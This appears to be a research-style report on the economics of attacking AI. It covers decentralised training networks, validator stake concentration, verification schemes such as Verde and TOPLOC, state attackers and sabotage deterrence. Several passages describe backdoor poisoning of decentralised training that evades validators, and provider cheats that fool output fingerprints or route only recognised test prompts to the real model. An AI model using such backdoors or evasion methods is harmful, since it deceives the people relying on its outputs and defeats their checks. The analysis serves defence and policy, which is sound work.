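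Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays people in its own currency, TAO, for doing AI work. Prime Intellect and Gensyn are companies that develop ways to pool other people's computers, and Nous Research runs a similar network called Psyche. All of them are small by frontier standards. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the largest models trained on such networks had used about a thousandth as much computing as models such as xAI's Grok 4, and the largest active network ran at about 1/300 of the speed of a frontier data centre.

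Pooled training has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier training has grown fivefold a year. If both trends continued, pooled training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen by 2030, mainly because the networks would have trouble attracting enough chips.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest run with open participation. The table compares that run with three others.

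| Run | Size | Who could take part | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B, on Bittensor | 72 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens | Anyone | A validator scores each contribution |
| INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect | 10 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | Approved participants | Choosing who takes part |
| INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect | 32 billion parameters, post-training only | Untrusted machines, which generated text | Random audits |
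| Consilience, Nous Psyche | 40 billion parameters, 1.2 trillion tokens | Approved participants | Choosing who takes part |

Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, eight times as many as INTELLECT-1, by a common rule of thumb that multiplies parameters by tokens and then by six. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, slightly above the 65.6 per cent scored by Meta's Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023. Corrupting it would therefore be worth far less to most attackers than corrupting a frontier model. Infiltrating its training run would also have been much cheaper, because each participant needed at least eight B200 chips, and eight cost about $1,100 a day to rent at August 2026 prices.

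Gensyn's main contribution here is Verde, a method for settling disputes about who computed something correctly. The company has published tests of it on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

### Who holds the votes on Bittensor

Bittensor consists of subnets, each devoted to one kind of AI work. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) counted 128 subnets in March 2026, each with up to 256 participants. The total value of TAO was then $3.4 billion. Within a subnet, "miners" do the AI work and validators score it. The miners as a group receive 41 per cent of the new coins, the validators receive another 41 per cent, and the subnet's owner receives the remaining 18 per cent.

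The software weights each validator's scores by its stake, takes the median and trims scores far from it. This is meant to prevent validators with less than half the stake from controlling the result. The method is much closer to a blockchain's majority rule than anything at a laboratory, but it protects the network only if the stake is widely spread.

In early 2025, a small share of wallets held most of the stake in Bittensor's subnets. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) examined nearly two years of data from all 64 subnets then active. In the median subnet, the richest 1 per cent of wallets held 90 per cent of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 per cent of wallets could together control 51 per cent of the stake. In a subnet with 1,000 wallets, 10 to 20 would typically have had to collude to reach that share.

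Lui and Sun both work for FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI. Their data end the day before Bittensor changed how it values subnets, so concentration may be different now. Wallet data can also understate concentration when one person owns several wallets, or overstate it when one wallet pools many people's coins. Lui and Sun propose capping each wallet's stake at the 88th percentile, but a large holder could probably get around a cap by splitting its coins among several wallets.

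Buying a majority might not be very expensive either. The subnets' own tokens were worth $1.4 billion in total, or $11 million per subnet on average. An attacker who needed half of an average subnet's tokens would nominally pay $5.5 million. The actual cost would be higher because such a large order would raise the price, and the most valuable subnets would cost far more than the average.

### What a ledger can't settle

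A blockchain can prove that an account signed two conflicting payments, but it can't prove how a participant produced a training update, which is a long list of numbers. The ledger can record who submitted the update, when it arrived and what the network paid for it, but not whether the participant trained on the assigned text, copied somebody else's update or designed the numbers to plant a backdoor. Similarly, a ledger can preserve a model's answer permanently without showing which model produced it.

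Covenant-72B used a scoring system called Gauntlet, which *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) introduced with a run of a 1.2-billion-parameter model. As Lidin and colleagues describe it, each round works like this:

1. Participants train their own copies of the model for 30 steps on the text assigned to them, then upload a compressed record of how the weights changed.
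2. A validator applies an update to the model and measures whether the model gets better at predicting a small sample of text.
3. The validator compares the improvement on the participant's assigned text with the improvement on other text. If the other text improves more, the participant gets a negative score, because it probably copied the update or skipped its own work.
4. The validator combines this with quick checks on every participant, such as whether its copy of the model is up to date, and picks the contributors for that round.
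5. Everyone scales the chosen updates to a similar size before averaging them, so that no participant can dominate with an unusually large one.

This is a sensible defence against free riders, because it pays for updates that improve the model. It is less convincing against sabotage. An update could improve the model's predictions and also add a backdoor, and a small sample of ordinary text probably wouldn't contain the trigger. The validator also decides whose work counts, so an attacker who took over its account wouldn't need to outnumber the participants. The system would then have the same weakness as a centralised laboratory.

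### Poisoning by a minority

Experiments suggest that even one participant can do serious damage. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) studied a setup in which each participant handles a few of the model's layers and passes the results to the next. The attacker controlled only a middle group of layers and none of the training data, yet adding a trigger word reduced the model's alignment score from 80 to 6 per cent. After further safety training, the attack still worked in 60 per cent of cases.

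Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested a different arrangement, where organisations fine-tune small add-ons to a model and combine them with their neighbours'. A single poisoned add-on spread its backdoor to neighbours that had not trained on any poisoned examples. Their models then refused, on average, 48 to 63 per cent of prompts containing the trigger. Having each participant test its neighbours' add-ons before combining them cut that rate to at most 2.2 per cent. A perfect detector would have done only 0.6 percentage points better.

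That result is impressive, but it comes from two datasets and one kind of misbehaviour. *SENTINEL* (2026) reports good results for the layer-by-layer arrangement too. In tests covering more than 75 attack setups, its checks scored above 90 per cent on F1, which penalises both missed attackers and false alarms. But these attacks were meant to disrupt training. A participant who plants a backdoor, as in the experiment by Ersoy and colleagues, has good reason to let training continue normally.

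A 51 per cent threshold is therefore a poor guide to whether the finished model is safe. In a run with 20 equal participants, an outsider would need to add 21 to outnumber them, which would cost about $23,000 a day if each used eight rented B200s. Adding a single participant would cost $1,100 a day and might be enough to compromise the model. A larger honest majority may not prevent this, because Souly and colleagues found that backdoors needed a nearly constant number of poisoned examples regardless of dataset size.

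### Repeating the work, with a referee

The most direct check is to have somebody else do the same work. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) designed *Verde* so that a client with little computing power can find out which of two providers is wrong:

1. The client gives both providers the same model, data and instructions. If their results match, the client accepts them.
2. If the results differ, each provider sends the referee hashes of the copies it saved during training. The referee finds where the two sets of hashes first disagree.
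3. The providers rerun that stretch of training and save copies more often. They repeat this until they have found the single training step where they part ways.
4. They send hashes for each operation in that step, such as one matrix multiplication, and the referee finds the first on which they disagree.
5. The referee checks that operation and rejects the result of the provider who got it wrong.

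The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing required to run the model. Providers that save 20 copies at each stage have to rerun less than 6 per cent of the training. With 100 copies they rerun about 1 per cent, but for a model with 8 billion parameters those copies take up several terabytes.

The honest providers' results must match exactly, which is hard because computers round numbers as they add them. Adding the same three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and different chips use different orders. Gensyn wrote software that makes them all use the same order. On an A100 chip, it made training a 1-billion-parameter model take 67 per cent longer and fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model take 126 per cent longer. Because two providers each do all the work, the total cost is about 3.3 times the ordinary cost in the first case and 4.5 times in the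 second. The published version works on only one chip at a time, whereas a frontier training run uses tens of thousands.

Verde guarantees the right result if at least one provider is honest. If all of them return the same wrong answer, no dispute arises, so the error goes undetected. When the client picks *k* providers at random from a large network and an attacker controls a share *f* of it, the attacker controls all *k* with a probability of about *fᵏ*. If the attacker controls 30 per cent of the network and each job uses two providers, that probability is 9 per cent. An attacker who needs to corrupt only one of 50 jobs would then succeed 99 per cent of the time. Using three providers reduces the chance per job to 2.7 per cent but raises the cost by half.

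### Fingerprints of a model's answers

Repeating every computation is expensive, so some networks check a summary of the computation instead. *TOPLOC* (2025), by Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, describes Prime Intellect's method. While a model writes an answer, the provider records the 128 largest numbers in the model's last internal layer once every 32 tokens and encodes them in 258 bytes. The largest numbers are used because rounding affects them least. The checker runs the same model over the finished text and looks for the same large numbers in the same places, allowing for small differences between chips.

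*INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports that checking an answer can be up to 100 times faster than generating it. This is because the checker has the whole text and can process all of it at once, while the provider had to produce it one token at a time. Creating the fingerprint adds about a quarter of a millisecond per token.

In their own tests of TOPLOC, Ong and colleagues detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. But *TensorCommitments* (2026), which proposes a rival method, measured a detection rate of 82.59 per cent for TOPLOC and 96.02 per cent for its own. *DiFR* (2025) reports that TOPLOC's single threshold misses small changes such as quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save money.

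A provider can cheat without changing the fingerprint by having a small, cheap model write the answer and using the correct model only to calculate the fingerprint. Ong and colleagues acknowledge this gap and expect that minor changes to a prompt or slight fine-tuning would also be hard to detect. Failing to detect fine-tuning matters most if the provider is hostile, because a backdoored model may differ only slightly from the real one.

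### Proofs, and models nobody else can run

Proof of learning is meant to show that someone actually trained a model. The trainer saves copies of the model during training, and a checker reruns the stretches where the weights changed most, assuming that honest training usually changes them gradually. A related method tests whether each saved copy has partly memorised the text it had just trained on. Neither method offers a guarantee, since a cheat may be able to keep every change small. Arun and colleagues cite several practical attacks and conclude that these methods are perhaps suitable only for low-value work.

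Zero-knowledge proofs are much stronger. They give mathematical evidence that a computation followed a stated program, without revealing private data such as the model's weights, but they are slow to produce. In early 2025, Arun and colleagues put the work of producing a proof at 10,000 or more times that of running the program. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the most efficient complete system took 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as the model takes to read its input. The two ratios have different baselines, but the improvement is clearly large. The proofs still cover a version of the model with simplified arithmetic, which isn't quite the one the provider runs for customers.

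Customers of a closed frontier model can't use Verde or TOPLOC, because the checker needs the weights. A signed receipt from the provider doesn't help customers who suspect the provider itself, and confidential computing requires them to trust the chip's manufacturer instead. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a test that needs only ordinary access. The customer compares the provider's short answers with those from a copy of the model they trust. A provider that recognises the test questions could send them to the real model and use a cheaper one for everything else.

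### How much collateral audits require

Repeating every job would take too much computation, but a network can check some at random and confiscate collateral from providers that cheat. In INTELLECT-2, providers earned rewards for valid work and faced penalties for invalid work, and they didn't know in advance which batches Prime Intellect's validators would check.

Suppose a provider gains *g* by cheating on a job, and an auditor checks a share *p* of all jobs. A provider who gets caught loses the collateral *S* and gains nothing. Cheating then brings in (1 − *p*)*g* on average and costs *pS*. It doesn't pay if *pS* is larger, which means that

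$$S > \frac{g(1-p)}{p}$$

If the auditor checks 5 per cent of jobs, the collateral has to be more than 19 times the gain.

| Share of jobs checked | Collateral for a $10 gain | Collateral for a $1 million gain |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | over $990 | over $99 million |
| 5% | over $190 | over $19 million |
| 20% | over $40 | over $4 million |
| 50% | over $10 | over $1 million |

These figures are illustrative, but they show why fees are a poor guide to the right stake. A provider who is paid $10 for a job and skips the work saves at most what the job would have cost. *One Token Is Enough* describes this kind of cheat, a provider who wants to spend less on serving customers. Collateral of $200 is enough to deter such a provider.

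An outsider might value a corrupted result at $1 million, for example because a company will use it to train an important model. The job still pays $10, but the collateral now has to exceed $19 million to deter cheating. If the collateral is only $200, the provider expects to lose about $10 by cheating, so the outsider could get the corrupted result by bribing the provider with around $11. Network operators who set collateral based on fees would not know about this exposure.

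Requiring $19 million in collateral from every participant isn't practical. INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines. If each had a separate owner, the total collateral would be over $15 billion, more than four times the value of all TAO in March 2026. At an illustrative annual rate of 4 per cent, locking up that collateral would cost about $600 million a year.

The formula also assumes that every audit detects cheating. If an audit detects only a share *d* of cheating, *pd* replaces *p*. At TOPLOC's independently measured detection rate of 82.59 per cent, the multiple rises from 19 to about 23. For cheating that leaves the fingerprint unchanged, *d* is zero and no amount of collateral is enough. Collateral must also cover all the jobs a provider has in progress. A provider that cheats on 100 jobs worth $10 each before the first audit would keep $950 on average, so the $190 in the table would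 have to rise to about $956.

Checking more jobs is often cheaper than demanding more collateral. If checking a fingerprint takes a hundredth of the computing used to generate the answer, an auditor could check every answer for about 1 per cent of the original cost. The network would then need no collateral against cheating that the fingerprint can detect. Checking everything with Verde at least doubles the cost, so a network might use it only for the results that outsiders would pay most to corrupt.

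### Qubic's campaign against Monero

Owners of general-purpose computers can switch them to work for whoever pays most. In August 2025, Qubic, a blockchain network that advertises itself as a platform for AI, used this flexibility to challenge Monero, a cryptocurrency designed for privacy that ordinary processors can mine. Qubic directed its participants' machines to mine Monero, sold the coins they earned, and used the money to pay participants bonuses and buy back its own currency, QUBIC. This resembles Bonneau's idea of a mining pool that pays more than the going rate.

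Qubic announced a "51% takeover" of Monero. Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, identified the blocks Qubic mined and found that they averaged 23.38 per cent of the total through mid-October. In the ten periods when Qubic was most disruptive, its share averaged 28.33 per cent. Its share passed 50 per cent in a few hours but never over a whole day.

Without a lasting majority, Qubic tried selfish mining, keeping new blocks secret for a while so that other miners would waste work on blocks the network would later discard. The standard model predicts that a miner with 28.33 per cent of the power, whose blocks usually lose ties, will get 24.56 per cent of the rewards. Qubic got 25.75 per cent of the accepted blocks in those ten periods, slightly more than the model predicts but less than honest mining would be expected to yield. Over those periods and the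 quieter intervals that followed them, the network accepted 11,045 Qubic blocks, 4.0 per cent fewer than the 11,505 expected from honest mining.

The shortfall in blocks allows a rough estimate of the campaign's cost, which Lee and Kim don't give in dollars. Monero pays miners 0.6 coins per block, so the 460 missing blocks were worth about $81,000 at the mid-October price of $293.15. Qubic's accepted blocks over the whole study earned about $2.2 million at that price. The $81,000 excludes electricity, the bonuses and the work of running the campaign, but it suggests an attacker can disrupt a currency of this size while recovering most of the cost from mining rewards.

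During the disruption, miners on both sides lost more blocks than usual, and Monero's software had to replace longer stretches of the record. Monero users responded by monitoring Qubic's network, reconstructing its secret blocks and publishing them early where they could. Qubic then encrypted its messages and held back the transactions needed to rebuild a block. Lee and Kim couldn't establish whether publishing the blocks early affected the result.

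If Qubic wanted to hurt confidence in Monero, it doesn't seem to have succeeded. Monero's price was 1.0 per cent lower on 17 October than on 1 August, while QUBIC's was 43.2 per cent lower. The prices don't show what caused either change, and Qubic may have valued the publicity. But its miners' bonuses depended partly on the price of QUBIC, so the fall would make the same offer less attractive a second time.

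## How costs differ when the attacker is a state

Qubic had to pay miners to join its campaign against Monero, and it needed to earn most of the money back. A government can tax its citizens, give orders to companies and choose what its police investigate, and it may not care whether an attack brings in any revenue. The condition for a worthwhile attack, *P*·*V* > *C* + *q*·*F*, still applies, but the values of its terms can be very different for a government.

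### Each term for a state

A criminal's *V* is mostly money, but a state's can also include the value of delaying a rival. Suppose a government spends $100 billion a year trying to catch up with another country's AI industry, and thinks delaying that industry by six months is worth six months of this spending, or $50 billion. If an operation has a one-in-ten chance of causing the delay, its expected gain is $5 billion. A government that can carry it out for $1 billion will do so unless the expected penalty exceeds $4 billion. A criminal with the same odds of extorting $20 million from the same developer wouldn't spend more than $2 million. These figures are illustrative, and a real *V* is hard to estimate because governments rarely put a dollar value on delaying a rival.

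The cost of an attack, *C*, can be lower for a state because it can compel companies to help, seize what it needs, or use capabilities it has already paid for. RAND reports that the US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, plus $2.6 billion for training. North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million, and a former FBI director implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers. These governments pay their hackers whether or not they attack an AI company, so attacking one adds little to their spending.

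*F* changes the most. A court can't imprison a foreign intelligence service as it can a bribed employee, so the state risks exposure, sanctions and retaliation instead. Russian intelligence hid malicious code in a product from SolarWinds, an American software company, and about 18,000 customers installed it. In 2021, the United States responded by expelling ten diplomats and imposing sanctions, including on several Russian technology companies. That was a small penalty for an operation of that size, but a state that bombs a data centre could start a war. Because the possible penalties vary so widely, *F* is much harder to estimate for a state than for a criminal.

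### RAND's five classes of attacker

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* ranks attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5:

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| OC1 | Hobbyist | 1 | Several days | up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker, attacking opportunistically | 1 | Several weeks | up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate | 10 | Several months | up to $1 million |
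| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored group | 100 | One year | up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Top cyber power, on its highest priorities | 1,000 | Several years | up to $1 billion |

OC3 also includes insiders, who have less money and skill than a syndicate but already have access. The 1,000 people in an OC5 operation include hackers, spies and specialists in physical operations, and their expertise is years ahead of anything public.

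An OC4 budget comes to $100,000 per person for a year, which might not cover wages in a rich country. This figure is plausible only because the budget leaves out most of what the team uses. An OC4 group starts with "vast infrastructure" and can draw on state resources, such as legal cover and the interception of communications. An OC5 group also has access that its government has developed over decades. A criminal gang that raised $1 billion could hire 1,000 engineers, but it couldn't buy them immunity from arrest or an agent who joined the target company ten years ago.

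The experts' feasibility scores show where these advantages matter. RAND attached a range of probabilities to each score, giving the chance that one operation succeeds with a particular method:

| Method | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bribery | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Compromising code that the target uses | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Access to unknown software flaws at scale | 20–40% | 60–80% | over 80% |
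| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 20–40% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Getting an agent hired | up to 20% | 40–60% | over 80% |
| Armed break-in | up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% |

Criminals do nearly as well as states at bribery and compromising code, where money and skill are enough. They fall far behind when a method needs state powers or years of preparation. Based on the published scores, nine of the 38 methods are probably out of reach for everyone up to OC3 but feasible for OC5, although the count in RAND's text is eight.

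These expert judgements concern stealing weights, so they are weaker evidence about sabotage, because a state can destroy a data centre without reaching the weights. RAND also generally assumes a foreign state working in secret. It warns that developers will have a much harder time in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic targets.

A state won't necessarily use its most expensive methods. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, applied the same five classes to the theft of research ideas. Their experts thought exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees gave even an OC1 attacker a feasible way in. An agency with a $1 billion budget can take the same route for $1,000. Defending against OC4 and OC5 attackers is much more expensive, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say companies may need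 their own government's help.

### Buying the supplier

In 1970, the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought Crypto AG for $5.75 million, or nearly $50 million in today's money. Crypto AG was a Swiss company that made encryption machines for governments. Its new owners had it sell machines with weaknesses that let them read the customers' messages. *The Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF exposed the operation in 2020 and reported that Crypto AG had supplied more than 120 countries.

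Those customers helped to pay for the spying. By 1975, the company's annual sales had reached 51 million Swiss francs, about $19 million, and the two agencies shared the profits. The operation may therefore have made money overall, which few attackers on AI infrastructure could hope to do.

The purchase price leaves out the risk involved and the decades of work needed to design the weaknesses and keep them secret. In 1992, Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, who knew nothing about the arrangement, and held him for nine months until the company paid $1 million for his release. In 1993, the BND, worried about exposure, sold its share for $17 million to the CIA, which kept the company until 2018.

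Crypto AG shows that control of a trusted supplier can cost far less than the information it yields is worth. But its price is a poor guide to what an AI company would cost today. Nvidia is paying about 260 times as much for Hugging Face, after adjusting for inflation, and regulators are examining the purchase. A state would probably find it easier to buy a small supplier that is little known outside the industry.

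### Weakening products without buying the company

The US National Security Agency (NSA) also tried to influence companies it didn't own. According to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, the agency budgeted $254.9 million in 2013 for a project to make commercial encryption products easier for it to break. It had spent more than $800 million on the project since 2011.

The budget gives no price for weakening a single product. One possible example is the $10 million that the security company RSA accepted, according to a 2013 Reuters report, to make a particular random-number generator the default in one of its products. Cryptographers had suspected for years that the generator contained a backdoor. RSA denied knowingly weakening its product. If the report is right, the payment equalled about 4 per cent of the project's 2013 budget. The rest presumably paid for other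 deals, technical work and failed attempts, so an agency planning a similar effort would have to budget far more than $10 million.

A deliberate weakness can also help a rival. In 2015, Juniper Networks discovered that intruders had altered firewall code that used the same generator, apparently to decrypt customers' traffic. A government that weakens software used by its own AI companies would run the same risk, and should include the expected damage to those companies in *C*.

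### Compulsion and seizure

Legal orders can be much cheaper than secret deals. In 2008, the US government threatened Yahoo with fines of $250,000 a day unless it handed over data under a surveillance law. Yahoo complied after losing in court. The NSA's Prism program, which collected data from Yahoo and other large technology companies, reportedly cost $20 million a year, less than a tenth of the encryption project's budget.

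Since September 2021, China has required companies that sell network products there to report newly discovered software flaws to a ministry within 48 hours. Brokers pay up to several million dollars for the most valuable of such flaws. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had contributed to greater use of unknown flaws by Chinese state hackers, though outsiders can't tell how many of the reports the hackers see.

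A state that can't compel a company may have to pay the market price. In 2016, the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and before the courts settled the matter, the FBI paid someone else to open the phone. Senator Dianne Feinstein said the price was $900,000.

The 2026 dispute between the US government and Anthropic shows the limits of government pressure on an AI company, although it did not involve an attack on the company's computers. In February, the Pentagon, which had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, demanded permission for all lawful military uses of its models. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private production, but instead labelled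 Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label put Anthropic's business with military contractors in doubt, and the company told a court that it might lose billions of dollars in revenue.

That loss would have been at least ten times the value of the contract, and the threat cost the government very little. Anthropic still refused. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. A government can therefore make refusal extremely expensive, but it can't be sure of getting what it wants, at least where companies can sue.

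A state may also have to pay for equipment it seizes. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property. At the Nebius rate, requisitioning 100,000 B300 chips for 90 days would cost the government $2.05 billion, the same as any other customer would pay, but it would get the chips immediately during a shortage. A government that refused to pay would save that money but might discourage companies from building their next cluster in its country.

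Other countries can also retaliate. In September 2025, the Dutch government issued an order giving itself the power to block decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China responded by stopping exports from Nexperia's factory in China, and carmakers ran short of parts. The Dutch suspended the order in November. It had cost the government almost nothing, but China's response caused heavy losses for industry.

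### Where a state pays more

Export controls can make computing capacity more expensive for a state than for an ordinary buyer. In July 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that servers with Nvidia's B200 chips, which the United States doesn't allow companies to sell to China, were selling there for about 50 per cent more than in the United States. The same premium would raise the estimated price of 100,000 B300 chips from $7.5 billion to $11.25 billion.

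Supply might be a larger obstacle than price. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. At that rate, a buyer who wanted 100,000 chips would need most of a year's supply. The premium also doesn't apply to every chip, since SMM's figures implied that an H100 rented for less in China than Silicon Data's rate. Export controls add little to the cost of sabotage, because a saboteur doesn't need a frontier cluster.

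National security reviews of foreign buyers make it harder for a state to acquire a company. A state can hide its role by using front companies, but this adds legal fees and delays and risks a scandal.

An intelligence agency has more to lose than a criminal when somebody discovers its tools. Suppose it uses the same tools to spy on 20 other targets, and its access to each is worth $10 million. If attacking an AI company carries a 20 per cent chance of exposing the tools and ending its access to all 20, the expected loss is $40 million, four times the maximum OC4 budget. Reusing a capability does make the next attack cheaper, as RAND says, but the agency also has to count the access it could lose. It may therefore save its best tools for the few targets it values most.

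### Deterrence through sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the low cost of sabotage could prevent a race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. A state that expected a rival to gain lasting dominance would sabotage the rival's project. If every state expected such sabotage, none would race. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and, as Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compares it to nuclear deterrence.

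*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage by states could escalate from cyberattacks and model poisoning to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. It suggests that a regime of such sabotage may emerge by default, and that the threat alone could be enough to make countries hold back.

Low cost is important to the argument, and the Gladstone estimate of $20,000 to $30,000 for disabling a $2 billion site appears to support it. But sabotage also has to be reliable. Suppose a country expects to gain *G* from winning the race and has to spend *K* to compete. If sabotage stops the project with probability *m*, racing is still worthwhile when

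$$(1-m)\,G > K$$

If the prize is worth $1 trillion and the project costs $100 billion, sabotage has to succeed more than nine times in ten to deter the country pursuing the prize, however little the sabotage costs. A lower success rate would be enough if that country also feared a war or a dangerous malfunction of its own AI. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why deterrence is difficult when the prize is very valuable, since the country being deterred has more reason to continue even as its rival has more reason to attack.

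Attacks on chips may also cause only a short delay. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips is doubling every year, and a strike destroys 90 per cent of it without disrupting deliveries. New deliveries would restore the original stock in about 11 months. The government could shorten the delay by giving the surviving chips to its leading developer. Destroying chip factories would do more lasting harm, but it would also hurt many other countries and be a much larger act of war.

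Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims, using the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and gives his own probability for each:

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---:|
| China expects near-total disempowerment if the US alone develops superintelligence | about 70% |
| Given that, China sabotages US projects and delays them by at least six months | about 60% |
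| Given both, the US backs down instead of risking a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying these estimates gives about 25 per cent. The result is sensitive to small changes in judgement, rising to 39 per cent if each estimate is ten points higher and falling to 15 per cent if each is ten points lower. Delaney acknowledges that the claims affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce response.

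Delaney thinks Russia might have more reason than China to attempt sabotage, because it can't compete in AI any other way. He adds that an attacker could insert a backdoor into a model or merely claim to have done so. If the claim made a military afraid to use its own model, it would have nearly the same effect as a real backdoor, at almost no cost. That might work once or twice, but a state that kept making false claims would soon lose credibility.

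### Detection and escalation

A state has to know that a rival is racing before it can respond. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says stability requires each side to see enough of the other's work and to be able to sabotage it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier proposal for an international moratorium, enforced if necessary by bombing illegal data centres. That proposal assumed countries could detect dangerous progress and stop it in time, and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on much the same assumption without a treaty.

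Satellites can detect a data centre but not a better training method running inside it. Delaney thinks China would probably have time to notice most kinds of progress, though a sudden breakthrough could surprise it. He also notes that there is no clear red line. A country could add chips and lengthen its training runs gradually, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack.

Supporters of MAIM have reasonable answers to some of these objections. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that intelligence agencies already spy on rival technology and prepare cyberattacks without needing much of a reason. Delaney adds that an unclear red line can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that nothing would. A saboteur could also start with minor cyberattacks, which would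 show that it was serious and leave time to negotiate.

The harder objection to answer is that better security could lead to escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would rest entirely on threats of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM might want developers to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what they were doing and stop it without missiles. But it would be hard to prevent thieves from using a weakness left for a foreign intelligence service, and a stolen model could speed up the race that MAIM was meant to slow.

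Iran and Ukraine have shown that countries will strike data centres during a war. Nobody knows whether China or the United States would bomb the other's data centres in peacetime, when each could answer with nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers reports that Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND consider threats to sabotage superintelligence projects "unilateral and coercive", but argues that they are self-defence. The threatened state might well agree with Rehman, and its view determines how it retaliates.

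Other researchers at RAND want to make sabotage less useful instead of threatening more of it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a more resilient AI industry, drawing on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Spare sites and protected copies of models would lower both *P* and *V* for an attacker, even one that no penalty could deter. They would also help a country that wanted to race, so resilience probably needs to be combined with the restraint Mazarr proposes.

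### Falling costs and the number of willing actors

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study published in August, models what happens as a dangerous AI capability becomes cheaper to reproduce. Each actor compares the capability's value with the cost of acquiring it. As that cost falls, more actors find the capability worth acquiring, and the authorities have to restrain more of them. Controls can therefore weaken even if the policy doesn't change.

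Suppose 3 actors value a capability at more than $10 billion, 30 at more than $1 billion and 300 at more than $100 million. If the cost of acquiring it falls from $10 billion to $100 million, the number of actors who want to acquire it rises from 3 to 300. If monitoring each actor costs $10 million a year, the annual cost of monitoring them all rises from $30 million to $3 billion. Sytsma recommends methods whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors increases. For example, checking sales at a few chip suppliers might cost much less than watching every possible buyer.

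Tools such as export controls raise the cost of acquisition and so buy time. If the cost halves every *h* months and a control multiplies it by *m*, the time bought is

$$T = h \log_2 m$$

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, better algorithms would offset a 50 per cent premium on chips in less than five months, and a tenfold increase in cost in a little over two years. This calculation assumes that the buyer learns about the new algorithms, legally or otherwise, and ignores limits on how many chips smugglers can supply, which could delay a large project for longer. It also applies only to reproducing an old capability, so a state trying to match the newest models would keep paying the premium.

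Sytsma's framework concerns acquiring AI, but the same reasoning applies to attacking it. If better models cut the cost of an intrusion from $10 million to $1 million, groups with OC3 budgets could afford attacks that once needed OC4 money. They still wouldn't have legal protection or decades of access. Sytsma expects the inputs that turn an AI capability into harm to stay scarce longer than the models, and advises governments to use the time they gain to protect those inputs. For attacks on infrastructure, the scarce inputs would include physical access to data centres and trusted jobs inside AI companies.

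### Criminals, contractors and state-owned firms

Many attackers fall between a state and a private criminal. Officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, took part in a 2014 breach of Yahoo that affected 500 million accounts. They also hired Karim Baratov, a hacker living in Canada, to break into accounts at other email providers. Baratov typically charged about $100 per account. A US court later sentenced him to five years in prison, but the officers stayed in Russia. In effect, the FSB passed part of *F* to a contractor who charged little to take it on.

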